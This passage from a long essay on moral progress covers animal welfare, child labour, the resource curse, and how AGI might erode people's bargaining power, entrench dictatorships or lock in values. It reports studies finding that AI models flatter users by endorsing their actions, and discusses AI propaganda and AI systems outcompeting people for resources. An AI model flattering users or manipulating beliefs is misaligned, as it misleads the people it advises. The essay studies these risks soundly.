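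These figures fit poorly with the prosperity explanation. Countries with higher incomes tend to kill more chickens per person, with a correlation of 0.45, according to Haines's *Land animal slaughter by country*. Wealth lets people afford meat as well as care about animals. But wealth alone does not determine how much meat they eat. Germany slaughtered 8.7 land animals per person in 2021 and the United States 28.9, although trade accounts for some of the difference.

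### What people say, buy and vote for

In surveys, 84 per cent of Europeans call the welfare of farmed animals important, and 78 per cent of Americans would prefer to buy cage-free eggs. But one American study estimated that 55 per cent of people would pay nothing extra for such eggs, 26 per cent would pay $2.51 more per dozen, and 19 per cent would pay $3.74 more. In an experiment described by Faunalytics, people's willingness to pay for slower-growing chickens depended heavily on what they had just read, which makes it poor evidence of a settled moral view. After positive coverage, 45 per cent would pay over a dollar more per pound, and after negative coverage nobody would pay more than 40 cents.

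Actual purchases are better evidence than stated prices. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 students in four large university classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students assigned to the meat topic agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those assigned to charitable giving.

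The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of these students. The share of meal purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. Moral argument thus changed both opinions and behaviour, which supports the discovery explanation more directly than any survey trend. But the effect on purchases was modest even where students could easily choose another meal, and the study does not show whether it lasted for years.

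People are more generous to farm animals when they vote than when they shop. In 2008 and again in 2018, about 63 per cent of Californians voted for laws against close confinement of farm animals. As late as 2015, only 6 per cent of American hens lived outside cages, so many of these voters must have been buying eggs from caged hens.

That isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Suppose a woman would pay one cent to spare one hen from a cage. Cage-free eggs would cost her $20 more a year and spare about one hen, so she doesn't buy them. A law requiring cage-free eggs in her town of 10,000 people would also cost her $20, but it would spare about 10,000 hens, which is worth $100 to her, so she votes for it. If the law cost her $150, she would vote against it.

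Voters who care very slightly about each animal can therefore pass a cheap law but reject an expensive one. The other votes fit this pattern. In 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a plan to end factory farming over 25 years, which would also have applied to imports. In a 2017 survey 47 per cent of Americans said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but in 2024 about 64 per cent of Denver voters rejected one for their city. Surveys that do not mention a cost are probably a poor guide to what people would accept.

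### Progress or catastrophe

Cofnas accepts Buchanan and Powell's point about animals and concludes that oppressed groups can often force others to care about them but do not always have to. Empathy then has to explain the cases where they did not use force. It explains why the first British law protected horses and cattle, which people saw beaten in the street, and why almost no country gives fish much protection when they are killed. It explains less well why Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which the government included after a scientific review found strong evidence that they can suffer. Including them on that evidence looks like discovery, but the act only makes ministers respond to a committee's advice and does not ban boiling lobsters alive.

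The cost of a reform is a better guide to whether it will succeed than the arguments for it. England and Wales banned fur farming in 2000, and in 2013 the EU completed a ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals. Few people had to give up anything they valued because of these bans. Similar arguments have done far less for meat chickens, whose welfare is much more expensive to improve.

The scale of farming is a strong reason to share MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about groups without a voice. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that people now kill about 200 million chickens a day. This growth shows that rising concern for animals failed to restrain a profitable practice as it spread. It does not show that people care less than they used to, since most people in 1900 were too poor to buy much chicken.

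The number of land animals killed rose by 1.85 per cent in 2024, or about 1.6 billion. If most of these were chickens that lived for about six weeks, the increase added roughly 180 million animals alive at any one time. That is more than all the hens still in cages in the EU, which the Commission may take until 2040 to release. The record since 1960 is therefore progress in what people believe they owe animals, but almost certainly regress in total suffering, unless farmed animals suffer very little or their lives are mostly good.

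The two readings are compatible. People sometimes help a group that has no power over them, so bargaining cannot be the whole explanation of moral progress. But they have done so mainly when it required little sacrifice. British abolition is the best evidence that people will accept larger losses for others, and even there the slaves, unlike farmed animals, could revolt and tell their own stories.

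### Young children

Young children have almost as little leverage as animals, yet they have gained much more. From 1833, British law barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimate that the number of children in child labour fell from 246 million in 2000 to 138 million in 2024, although the number of children in the world grew. Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, and more than 60 countries have since done the same.

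Unlike chickens, most children have parents who love them and who can vote and sue. Adults may also gain from protecting children, since a ban on child labour removes competitors for adult jobs, and schools train future workers. Adults also know from experience what it is like to be a child. Even so, Strimling and colleagues found a slight rise in acceptance of parents beating children, which shows that concern for children does not grow everywhere.

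Children without parents to defend them are a closer comparison. In Ireland, church-run institutions abused children in their care for decades. A national inquiry documented the abuse in 2009, after former residents had spoken out as adults. Unlike farmed animals, which will never be able to testify, these children eventually could, although for most of them it came too late.

### If meat no longer required animals

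Cheap substitutes, such as plant-based products or meat grown from animal cells, could end most animal farming without anyone caring more about animals. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. Fewer horses suffered from overwork, and nobody had to be persuaded that overworking them was wrong. Someone who thinks most working horses had lives worth living could regard the decline as a loss.

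Values may still change once treating animals well requires less sacrifice. Americans who no longer needed horses for work came to see them mostly as companions, and public opposition helped to close the country's last horse slaughterhouses in 2007. Some experimental evidence also suggests that eating animals affects what people believe about them. In 2010 the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian asked some people to eat dried beef and others to eat nuts. Those who ate the beef then expressed less moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. The study was small and measured an immediate effect, but if such effects accumulate over a lifetime, people who never ate meat might find the case against factory farming much easier to accept.

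Whaling shows why a substitute for an animal product is not always enough to protect the animal. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, but whalers then acquired steamships and explosive harpoons and found new customers, including makers of soap and margarine. They killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. By 1982, whales had become scarce and most countries no longer needed whale products, and governments agreed that year to suspend commercial whaling. Japan, where some people still wanted whale meat, resumed commercial hunting in 2019.

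Farmers also have reason to resist substitutes before these become cheap. In 2023 Italy banned the sale of meat grown from cells, and by the end of 2025 at least seven US states had banned or suspended its sale. If substitutes replace farmed meat anyway, most livestock farmers will eventually leave the business, and a law against factory farming will have fewer opponents. Such a law could protect animals if farming them later became profitable again. But people who stopped eating animals only because something else was cheaper would have learned nothing about how to treat other beings that cannot complain, including any digital minds they might create.

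## What happens to rights when AI replaces human labour and soldiers

Farmed animals have gained little partly because nobody has to bargain with them. Most people are in a stronger position because governments and companies need them to work, pay taxes and fight, but AGI could remove much of that need. If bargaining power explains a large part of moral progress, people could then lose rights they have won, even if nobody's moral beliefs changed first.

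The argument is that states and firms depend on people, which gives them a reason to respect people's rights. AGI would make them less dependent, so they would have less reason to respect those rights.

### Why states and firms need people

The first step is true today. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that for over a century about 60 per cent of US national product has gone to workers, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes on what people earn and buy. Taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022 (Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025).

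The second step is more open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers pushed them toward institutions that respond to citizens. Drago and Laine think powerful people and organizations look after others because it earns them money or because those others could threaten their power. A government builds schools, for example, because educated workers pay more tax.

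But being needed for their labour protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate and survive the consequences. Caribbean planters depended entirely on the people they enslaved, and landowners in the American South needed Black workers while keeping them from the polls. AGI therefore threatens people who now have the power to refuse more than those who never had it. It could even end some forced labour, as tractors replaced working horses, though the people released might not be any better off.

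Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers may also disobey orders, and that a government can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits them from. In 1917 troops in Petrograd joined the crowds that the tsar had ordered them to suppress, and he abdicated within days. Autonomous weapons would remove this protection if they reliably obeyed whoever commanded them.

### How much work AI has taken over

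Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI could compete for those too. Drago and Laine expect large companies first to stop hiring beginners and then to lay off staff from the bottom of the hierarchy upward. So far the evidence fits only the start of this process. In August 2026, in an update to a Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

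Workers' leverage may not fall steadily. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Workers could then have unusually strong leverage just before losing it, and might see little reason to ask for protection. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, which Drago and Laine mention, automation stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The third step of the argument therefore depends on AI doing nearly everything, including the last tasks that still require people.

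### Who would hold the power

Drago and Laine worry mainly about powerful people neglecting everyone else. They compare AGI to oil, because a few companies and governments could live on the income from it without needing most of the population. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have poorer citizens and worse governments.

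Kulveit and colleagues also worry that nobody would be in control. Managers, officials and voters might each hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, until even the rich and powerful could no longer change course. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its user asked. Changes in one area would speed up changes in others. For instance, a company that replaced its workers could spend the profits lobbying for laws that helped it replace more.

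A further argument, about culture, bears on the group-success explanation. Ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without depending on healthy human communities, which would weaken the link between a norm's success and its benefits to people. This is more speculative than the argument about taxes and soldiers, since so far AI systems have little influence over ideas except through people.

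The two works also propose different remedies. Drago and Laine want technology that makes individuals more productive, so that they stay economically useful. They fear that centralized control of AI would bring about the curse they want to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI and limiting what AI may decide, with countries coordinating on both. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

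Neither work treats incentives as the only cause of good treatment. Drago and Laine also attribute states' growing concern for people to Enlightenment ideas and wealth, and they expect AI to add to wealth. How much people have to fear therefore depends on how much of past progress came from incentives.

### A revolt that might fail

In the earlier example of the elite and the masses, a revolution always succeeded. The masses earned 40 a year and could get 55 by revolting, so the elite had to concede something. Suppose instead that a revolt can fail, and that failure leaves the masses with nothing. Revolting then gets them more than 40 on average only if the chance of success is above about 73 per cent (40 ÷ 55). Below that, the elite don't have to concede anything. If AI surveillance reduced the chance of success from 90 to 60 per cent, the threat of revolt would disappear, even though a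 revolt would still be more likely to succeed than fail.

Automation might also make people poorer, which would give them less to lose by revolting. If the masses' income fell from 40 to 10, they would gain on average from a revolt whenever its chance of success was above about 18 per cent. An elite that replaced its workers would therefore need much better security, or it would have to pay the masses not to revolt. If a revolt had a 30 per cent chance of success, it would give the masses 16.5 on average, so the elite could prevent it by raising their income from 10 to 16.5. They would still be much poorer than when they worked, and the elite could cut the payment as soon as its security improved.

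Some real people take terrible risks for their dignity or their children even when they can expect to lose by revolting, and others stay at home even when they can expect to gain, hoping that someone else will fight. But the example shows that AI could remove people's bargaining power without making revolt impossible. People who already have the vote would also be less secure. An elite that takes back the vote saves money until the threat of revolt returns, so if AI removed that threat permanently, even a very large one-off cost might not deter it.

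### Dictatorships with oil

Rentier states are the nearest thing to governments that don't need their people. They live mostly on income from a natural resource, usually oil, and have little need to tax their citizens. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, and this was true outside the Middle East too. One likely reason is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and reward their supporters. After reviewing later research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes dictatorships last longer.

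The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed that oil favours dictatorship. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also favour dictatorship, such as a history of weak institutions. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. This method, called country fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays constant. In their main model of 163 countries, more oil income did not reduce democracy and may have increased it slightly. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries individually. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19, and the other 26 had no conclusive pattern.

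Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two objections. One is that examining only the 53 countries leaves out a comparison group. Many of these countries became more democratic, but countries without oil democratised far more. The other objection is that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. One study they cite estimates that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil helps dictators by giving them money, it should have had little effect before the 1970s.

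The timing fits their explanation. In the table, oil producers are countries with oil income of more than $100 per person a year.

| Years | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, without oil | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

A country with a 3.70 per cent chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 56 per cent chance of doing so within 22 years. With a yearly chance of 1.56 per cent, that falls to about 29 per cent. Among producers with more than $500 per person, the yearly rate after 1980 was only 0.74 per cent.

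These are simple comparisons, but Andersen and Ross also found a harmful effect using Haber and Menaldo's own method once they allowed oil's effect to change in the early 1980s. The size of the effect is less certain. In one model, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They also admit they can't prove that the government takeovers caused the change. Still, they answer the main challenge well, because an average over two centuries would hide an effect that began in the last few decades.

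Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on existing democracies. Oil is therefore better evidence that AGI would make dictatorships last than that it would destroy democracies. Longer-lasting dictatorships would matter a great deal when most people live under them.

Oil-rich dictators also vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine discuss Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich dictators build welfare states when they face credible threats of revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine expect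 this incentive to help less in future, because AI surveillance and drones could remove the threat of revolt.

The small Gulf monarchies don't fully support either side. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but they have no vote and far fewer legal protections than citizens. Citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, receive free schooling, health care and often government jobs. The rulers may provide these benefits to secure citizens' loyalty, or because they regard citizens as their own people. In either case, people can keep generous benefits when the economy hardly needs their work, but Gulf citizens have not gained much say in government.

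### Why Norway is different

When Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969, it already had stable elections, an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. It remained one of the world's most democratic countries, and its government put much of the oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that good institutions established before a windfall can survive it.

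However, Norway has always needed its people. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. A democracy that could manage without its citizens' work would be a much harder test, and no country has yet been in that position.

The comparison with oil may understate the threat AGI poses to rights. A dictator with oil still needs loyal soldiers and officials, and because the oil will eventually run out, he has some reason to educate his people. Saudi Arabia, for example, has reformed its treatment of women while trying to reduce its dependence on oil. But the comparison may also overstate the threat, because many governments would have to tax AI profits earned by private companies, so power might remain divided between the government and those companies.

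### Would rivals still need free citizens?

Competition between states has sometimes helped ordinary people, because an educated and willing population made a state richer and its army stronger. Both works cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that states cannot freely choose how to organize themselves, since those that fall too far behind their rivals don't survive. A new technology can therefore make people worse off if it makes harsh states more competitive. In one of their historical examples, only small elites could afford bronze weapons, and they came to dominate their societies. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers could arm large parts of the population, and inequality fell. But Assyria and Rome also used large armies with iron weapons to conquer and enslave their neighbours.

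AGI could make generosity much less of a disadvantage in competition between states if machines produce far more than people need. Suppose that machines produce 1,000 units a year in each of two states, each with 100 people who add nothing to output. A generous state gives each person 8 units and has 200 left for weapons. A harsh one gives each person 4 and has 600 left, three times as much. If machines produced 100,000 units in each state, the two would have 99,200 and 99,600 left, so the harsh state's advantage would shrink to about 0.4 per cent.

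Keeping people in charge might put a state at a greater disadvantage than feeding them would. A state whose officers had to approve every military decision could lose to one whose machines acted within seconds, even if both were rich. Competition might therefore push states to take control away from people, while still letting states keep them comfortable. States could agree to keep people in command, but each would be tempted to cheat, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether an officer was making decisions or only approving what a machine proposed.

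Inclusive institutions could still have some advantages. A free press can expose a bad war plan before it fails, and allies may trust a government more when courts can restrain it. But a ruler might get much of this benefit from a few well-informed advisers who were free to disagree with him, without giving everyone a vote.

### People who do not work

Rights do not seem to depend on usefulness, since many people who do little or no paid work have kept theirs. About 40 per cent of Americans aged 16 or over have no job but have not lost the vote. Retired people are often among the most influential voters, and many countries have strengthened the rights of severely disabled people, who have very little economic leverage.

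Retired people and disabled people who can't work still have rights, which is a good objection to any claim that governments respect only those who earn money for them. It is a weaker objection to the argument that rights could erode once AGI replaces workers and soldiers, because people without jobs today live among a majority who have leverage. Workers love their parents and disabled children, and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether rights would last if nearly everyone lost their leverage at the same time.

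Societies have also failed before to protect people they regarded as useless. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 disabled people, whom its propaganda described as a burden on the nation. In August 1941, after Bishop Clemens von Galen had denounced the killings in a sermon, Hitler halted the main gassing programme, although doctors went on killing patients in other ways. Historians disagree about how much the protest mattered. But a government at war had good reason not to anger millions of Catholic workers and soldiers, and it would have had less reason if machines could have done their jobs.

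### Laws, shares and human jobs

People could also keep their position through property. Someone who owns shares in AI companies has an income without working, and courts already protect such ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite starting out much richer. Many aristocratic families still stayed wealthy for generations, however, which supports the case for property. The greater problem is that many people own little or nothing. A government could pay them an allowance, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give it power over people with no other income. Giving people shares outright would make them less dependent on the government, though they would still need it to enforce their ownership.

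The history of Native Americans is a warning about relying on law alone, because it shows that a group can win in court and still lose its land once few people with power need its help. In the eighteenth century Britain and France competed for Native nations as allies and trading partners. That competition was over by 1815, and in 1830 Congress authorized the removal of the eastern nations to land west of the Mississippi. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the US army expelled the Cherokee in 1838 anyway. Settlers also wanted the land for cotton, and most regarded the Cherokee as outsiders, so the case doesn't show that citizens of a modern democracy would be treated the same way.

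People may also choose to keep some jobs for humans. Many parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher even if a machine taught better. Drago and Laine reply that demand for teachers would remain, but that governments would have no incentive to pay for schools. This assumes that governments would no longer answer to parents, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. The reply works better for private purchases, since people without an income can't pay for tutors, nurses or musicians.

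To protect people's rights, the most important jobs to reserve for humans may be those of soldiers, police officers and judges. A law requiring humans in these roles would preserve their ability to refuse orders, and it could be worth having even if machines were cheaper and more accurate. Such a law would be easier to pass while voters still had leverage. It would be easier to keep for judges and the police than for soldiers, because a country that kept human soldiers could lose a war to one that had replaced them.

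### Losing influence without becoming poorer

People can lose power compared with others and still live better than before. If their share of all income fell from 100 to 1 per cent while total income grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times richer. Kulveit and colleagues call such a loss of influence relative disempowerment. They think it might not reduce people's quality of life, but still regard it as an enormous loss because people could no longer decide what the economy was for. This future would be moral progress if judged by material welfare but regress if judged by self-government.

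People without power may be fairly safe as long as nobody powerful wants what they have. Iceland has no army and almost no power to resist a large country, yet its people live very well. It belongs to a military alliance, and a conqueror would gain little beyond what trade already provides. But AI systems would need land, energy and raw materials, as people do, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that they might outcompete people for them. Entertainment and advice could become almost free while AI companies outbid ordinary people for the land that grows their food.

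## Whether abundance and better moral reasoning could continue the trend

Losing leverage would matter less if nobody had much to gain from mistreating people. AGI might bring this about, and the most hopeful view of the future after AGI starts from that possibility. On this view, past reforms came slowly because they were expensive, because frightened people distrust outsiders, and because good arguments took generations to spread. AGI could weaken all three obstacles.

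Past reforms support this view. Quakers gave up their slaves in Pennsylvania but not in Barbados, where it would have cost them far more, and voters have passed cheap laws for hens but rejected expensive ones. Growth makes any fixed cost easier to bear. A reform that takes 2 per cent of people's income today would take 0.002 per cent if they became a thousand times richer and the reform cost no more. Nobody would want slaves to cut sugar cane if machines did it for less. Fear might also decline if AI helped end hunger and most diseases, and Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that people who feel safe can adopt a more inclusive morality.

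If arguments drove moral progress, AI could supply far more of them. It could also settle many factual questions behind moral disputes. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI should clear up many such disagreements.

### Amodei's cumulative advantage

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect better values to win. He argues that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to dispute and that they build on one another, which destructive impulses often do not. Almost everyone agrees that children should not die of a preventable disease. From there it is easy to argue that all children deserve the same protection, and then that people should work together to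 provide it. Amodei thinks such steps tend to lead to liberal democracy and equal treatment under the law. He calls this a "statistical tendency", not a certainty, and thinks AI could get people there sooner.

The best evidence that values improve by default is probably Strimling and colleagues' finding that opinions tend to gain ground when arguments about harm and fairness support them. But extending concern from one's own children to everyone's has been the hard step. Rich countries still spend little on foreign aid, and many American slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule without freeing the people they enslaved. People can agree to each step of a moral argument and still not act on it when acting requires a sacrifice. Destructive impulses can also build on one another, since a king who conquers one province can use its taxes and soldiers to conquer the next.

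In the same essay, Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace as he expects it to favour health, because it can help both sides of a conflict. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. If that works, he has some hope that AI will favour democracy everywhere, partly because better education and mental health are associated with less support for authoritarian leaders. A tendency that depends on democracies gaining the lead is much weaker than one that follows from the force of moral intuitions.

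Amodei's later essays focus more on what could go wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he shares the fear that AI could destroy ordinary people's leverage over their rulers. He also warns that AI propaganda could win most people over to almost any ideology. That would undermine the mechanism he described in 2024, which works only if people judge arguments for themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he still thinks AI could help make liberty more secure than ever, but only if people act quickly. These warnings are compatible with a statistical tendency toward fairness, but they make it a poor guide to what will happen after AGI.

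### Superintelligent advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human. They imagine each person running billions of simulations of their own reflection, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Yet they doubt that people would reach the same conclusions or act on them.

Better moral reasoning may not continue the trend, partly because people may not want open-ended advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. People could use AI advisers in the same way. Others may ignore the conclusions that reflection would lead them to. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after years of reflection he would spend the money on strangers instead, but he will probably still buy the present. An AI could explain the reasoning to him, but an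 argument that would convince him after a million years of thought may not convince him in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

They also think that present agreement makes people's values look more alike than they are. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any aim. Once people have plenty of all three, they may find that they disagree about what to use them for. Two people who start walking from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers toward the same place, which a moral realist would dispute.

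Experiments suggest that chatbots' moral advice is influential and often flattering. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated an AI model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. The study measured readers' impressions of the advice, not whether it was correct. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Some of the advice favored the sacrifice and some opposed it. People's judgments moved toward the advice they had read, although most said they would have judged the same way without it.

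In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better, which gives companies that compete for users a reason to keep supplying them. Since franker replies left people more willing to make amends than flattering ones did, AI advice can improve moral judgment if people are willing to use advisers that disagree with them.

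In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse suggests why AI flattery may be hard to remove. He points out that a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of undisputed right answers to learn from. People often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so an AI may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

AI advice could also make people agree for the wrong reason. If most people consulted a few similar systems, their opinions might converge, much as the people in Sherif's dark room came to agree on how far the light seemed to move. Their agreement would be little more evidence of moral truth than the opinions of those few systems.

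### Where the extra money goes

Abundance might make people more generous even if their values stay the same. People's wants for themselves are fairly easy to satisfy, since a second house adds less to someone's life than the first. A wish to help others may fade much more slowly, because the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first.

Suppose that each time a woman doubles her spending on herself, the next dollar she spends on herself is worth half as much to her. A dollar she gives away is always worth the same to her, and the two dollars are worth the same when she spends $200,000 a year on herself.

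| Yearly income | Spent on herself | Given away | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $1.8 million | 90% |
| $200 million | $200,000 | $199.8 million | 99.9% |

Someone who cared a hundred times less about others would spend the first $20 million of his yearly income on himself, but if he earned $200 million a year, he would still give away 90 per cent. If AGI made everyone that rich, most of the world's spending could go to helping others even if people were only very weakly altruistic.

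However, the same reasoning applies to any wish that does not fade. Suppose the woman also wants to outrank her rivals, and that a dollar spent on status is always worth 1 per cent more to her than a dollar given away. She will then give nothing at any income. As people grow richer, more of their spending goes to whichever wish is hardest to satisfy, even if it is only slightly stronger than the next. Status is likely to be that wish, because rivals can keep outspending one another forever. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, gives the example of people collecting galaxies like stamps. Others might spend everything on a religion or a political cause, which would be unselfish but could still be mistaken.

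MacAskill and Moorhouse check the argument against today's billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5 per cent, they earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion of it, or roughly 6 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this only weak evidence. Some billionaires plan to give most of their money away later, and people who become billionaires may be unusually attached to wealth. Amodei says that he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though he complains that many rich people in technology have become cynical about philanthropy. Still, nearly all billionaires can already buy every ordinary comfort, so if abundance alone made people generous, they should be giving much more.

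The rich might not need to become more generous for poor people to benefit. If billionaires' fortunes grew a hundredfold and they still gave 6 per cent, they would give about $5 trillion a year, which could probably end extreme poverty many times over. The share they give matters more for groups that they could harm as well as help, because the other 94 per cent could pay for a great deal of exploitation.

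### Patient altruists

Altruists might also come to own a larger share of the world's wealth without persuading anyone to share their values. People who care about future generations have more reason to save than people who would rather spend now, and they might also have more children. If altruists started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 4 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of the total after about 475 years.

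MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that patient people aren't necessarily altruists. Someone who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to save, and a sect can save for its cause. The mechanism may also be too slow, because the most important decisions could come within a few decades of AGI.

### A dilemma about moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against moral convergence is a dilemma that starts from the dispute over moral realism. If realism is true, morality may require things that most people would find strange or unwelcome. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong is enough to motivate someone to avoid it. If it is, people may prefer not to learn a moral truth that would require large sacrifices, much as many now avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If it isn't, they may accept the truth and carry on as before.

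If antirealism is true, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on, and people who choose different ways of reflecting may end up with different values. Even two people who came to want the greatest total happiness might disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind can best have them. Better information and more consistent thinking might not settle the disagreement.

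The dilemma is less damaging to the idea of continued progress than it appears, because it sets a very high standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a "mostly-great future", which MacAskill defines as one at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. A world without war, poverty or cruelty might still fall far short of that. People can agree that torture is wrong without agreeing about the best possible experience, just as people of different religions could agree to abolish slavery. MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will on average have 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse says that even a future with a far smaller share could contain more good than all of history so far.

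One participant in the thread criticizes the essay for treating the best future as a destination, and compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. The participant would rather improve the ship than steer for a distant island it will probably miss. This view is closer to how past reforms happened, since most reformers were trying to end a particular wrong. Another participant asks whether AI would be a bad moral adviser if moral knowledge depends on a moral sense that machines lack. Moorhouse sees no strong reason why machines could not reason morally as humans do. But the question reveals an assumption that reflection is the main way to improve moral views. If people learn mostly by living under new rules and meeting those they once excluded, even a million years of simulated thought might add little.

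A realist can also question how much the strangeness of moral truth matters. Equality between the sexes would have seemed strange to most people in 1700, but their descendants accepted it in steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. People might reach a very unfamiliar morality the same way, given enough time.

### What could cut the process short

Abundance and better moral reasoning may not have enough time to continue the trend. In 1750 every major European colonial power allowed slavery. If one of those governments could have made its laws permanent, it would probably have made slavery permanent, and few of the people in charge would have objected. Rulers could not do this because they died, lost wars and had heirs who disagreed with them. An AI system that enforced its founders' instructions would not grow old or change its goals. Amodei expects AI-enabled dictatorships to be very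 hard to overthrow.

Even people with good intentions could lock in bad values. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help groups with different values trust one another. But such contracts could also bind later generations to their ancestors' mistakes. A liberal government that made its constitution unchangeable in 2030 might permanently exclude animals. Anyone who expects values to improve by default should be especially worried about this, because fixing values early would prevent the improvement they expect. MacAskill would rather aim for "viatopia", his term for a society where many moral views can flourish and people keep many possible futures open until they have thought carefully.

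Values could also go wrong without anyone locking them in. If the groups that copy themselves or seize resources fastest come to dominate, their values will shape the future, even if nearly everyone would have preferred something else. Software can multiply far faster than groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, so this kind of selection might take years instead of centuries.

Some false ideas might also be so persuasive that most people who heard them would adopt them and stop considering alternatives. Amodei wonders whether a powerful AI could invent a religion and convert millions of people. This is speculative, but eugenics spread among educated people in several democracies within a few decades.

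### Digital minds that never complain

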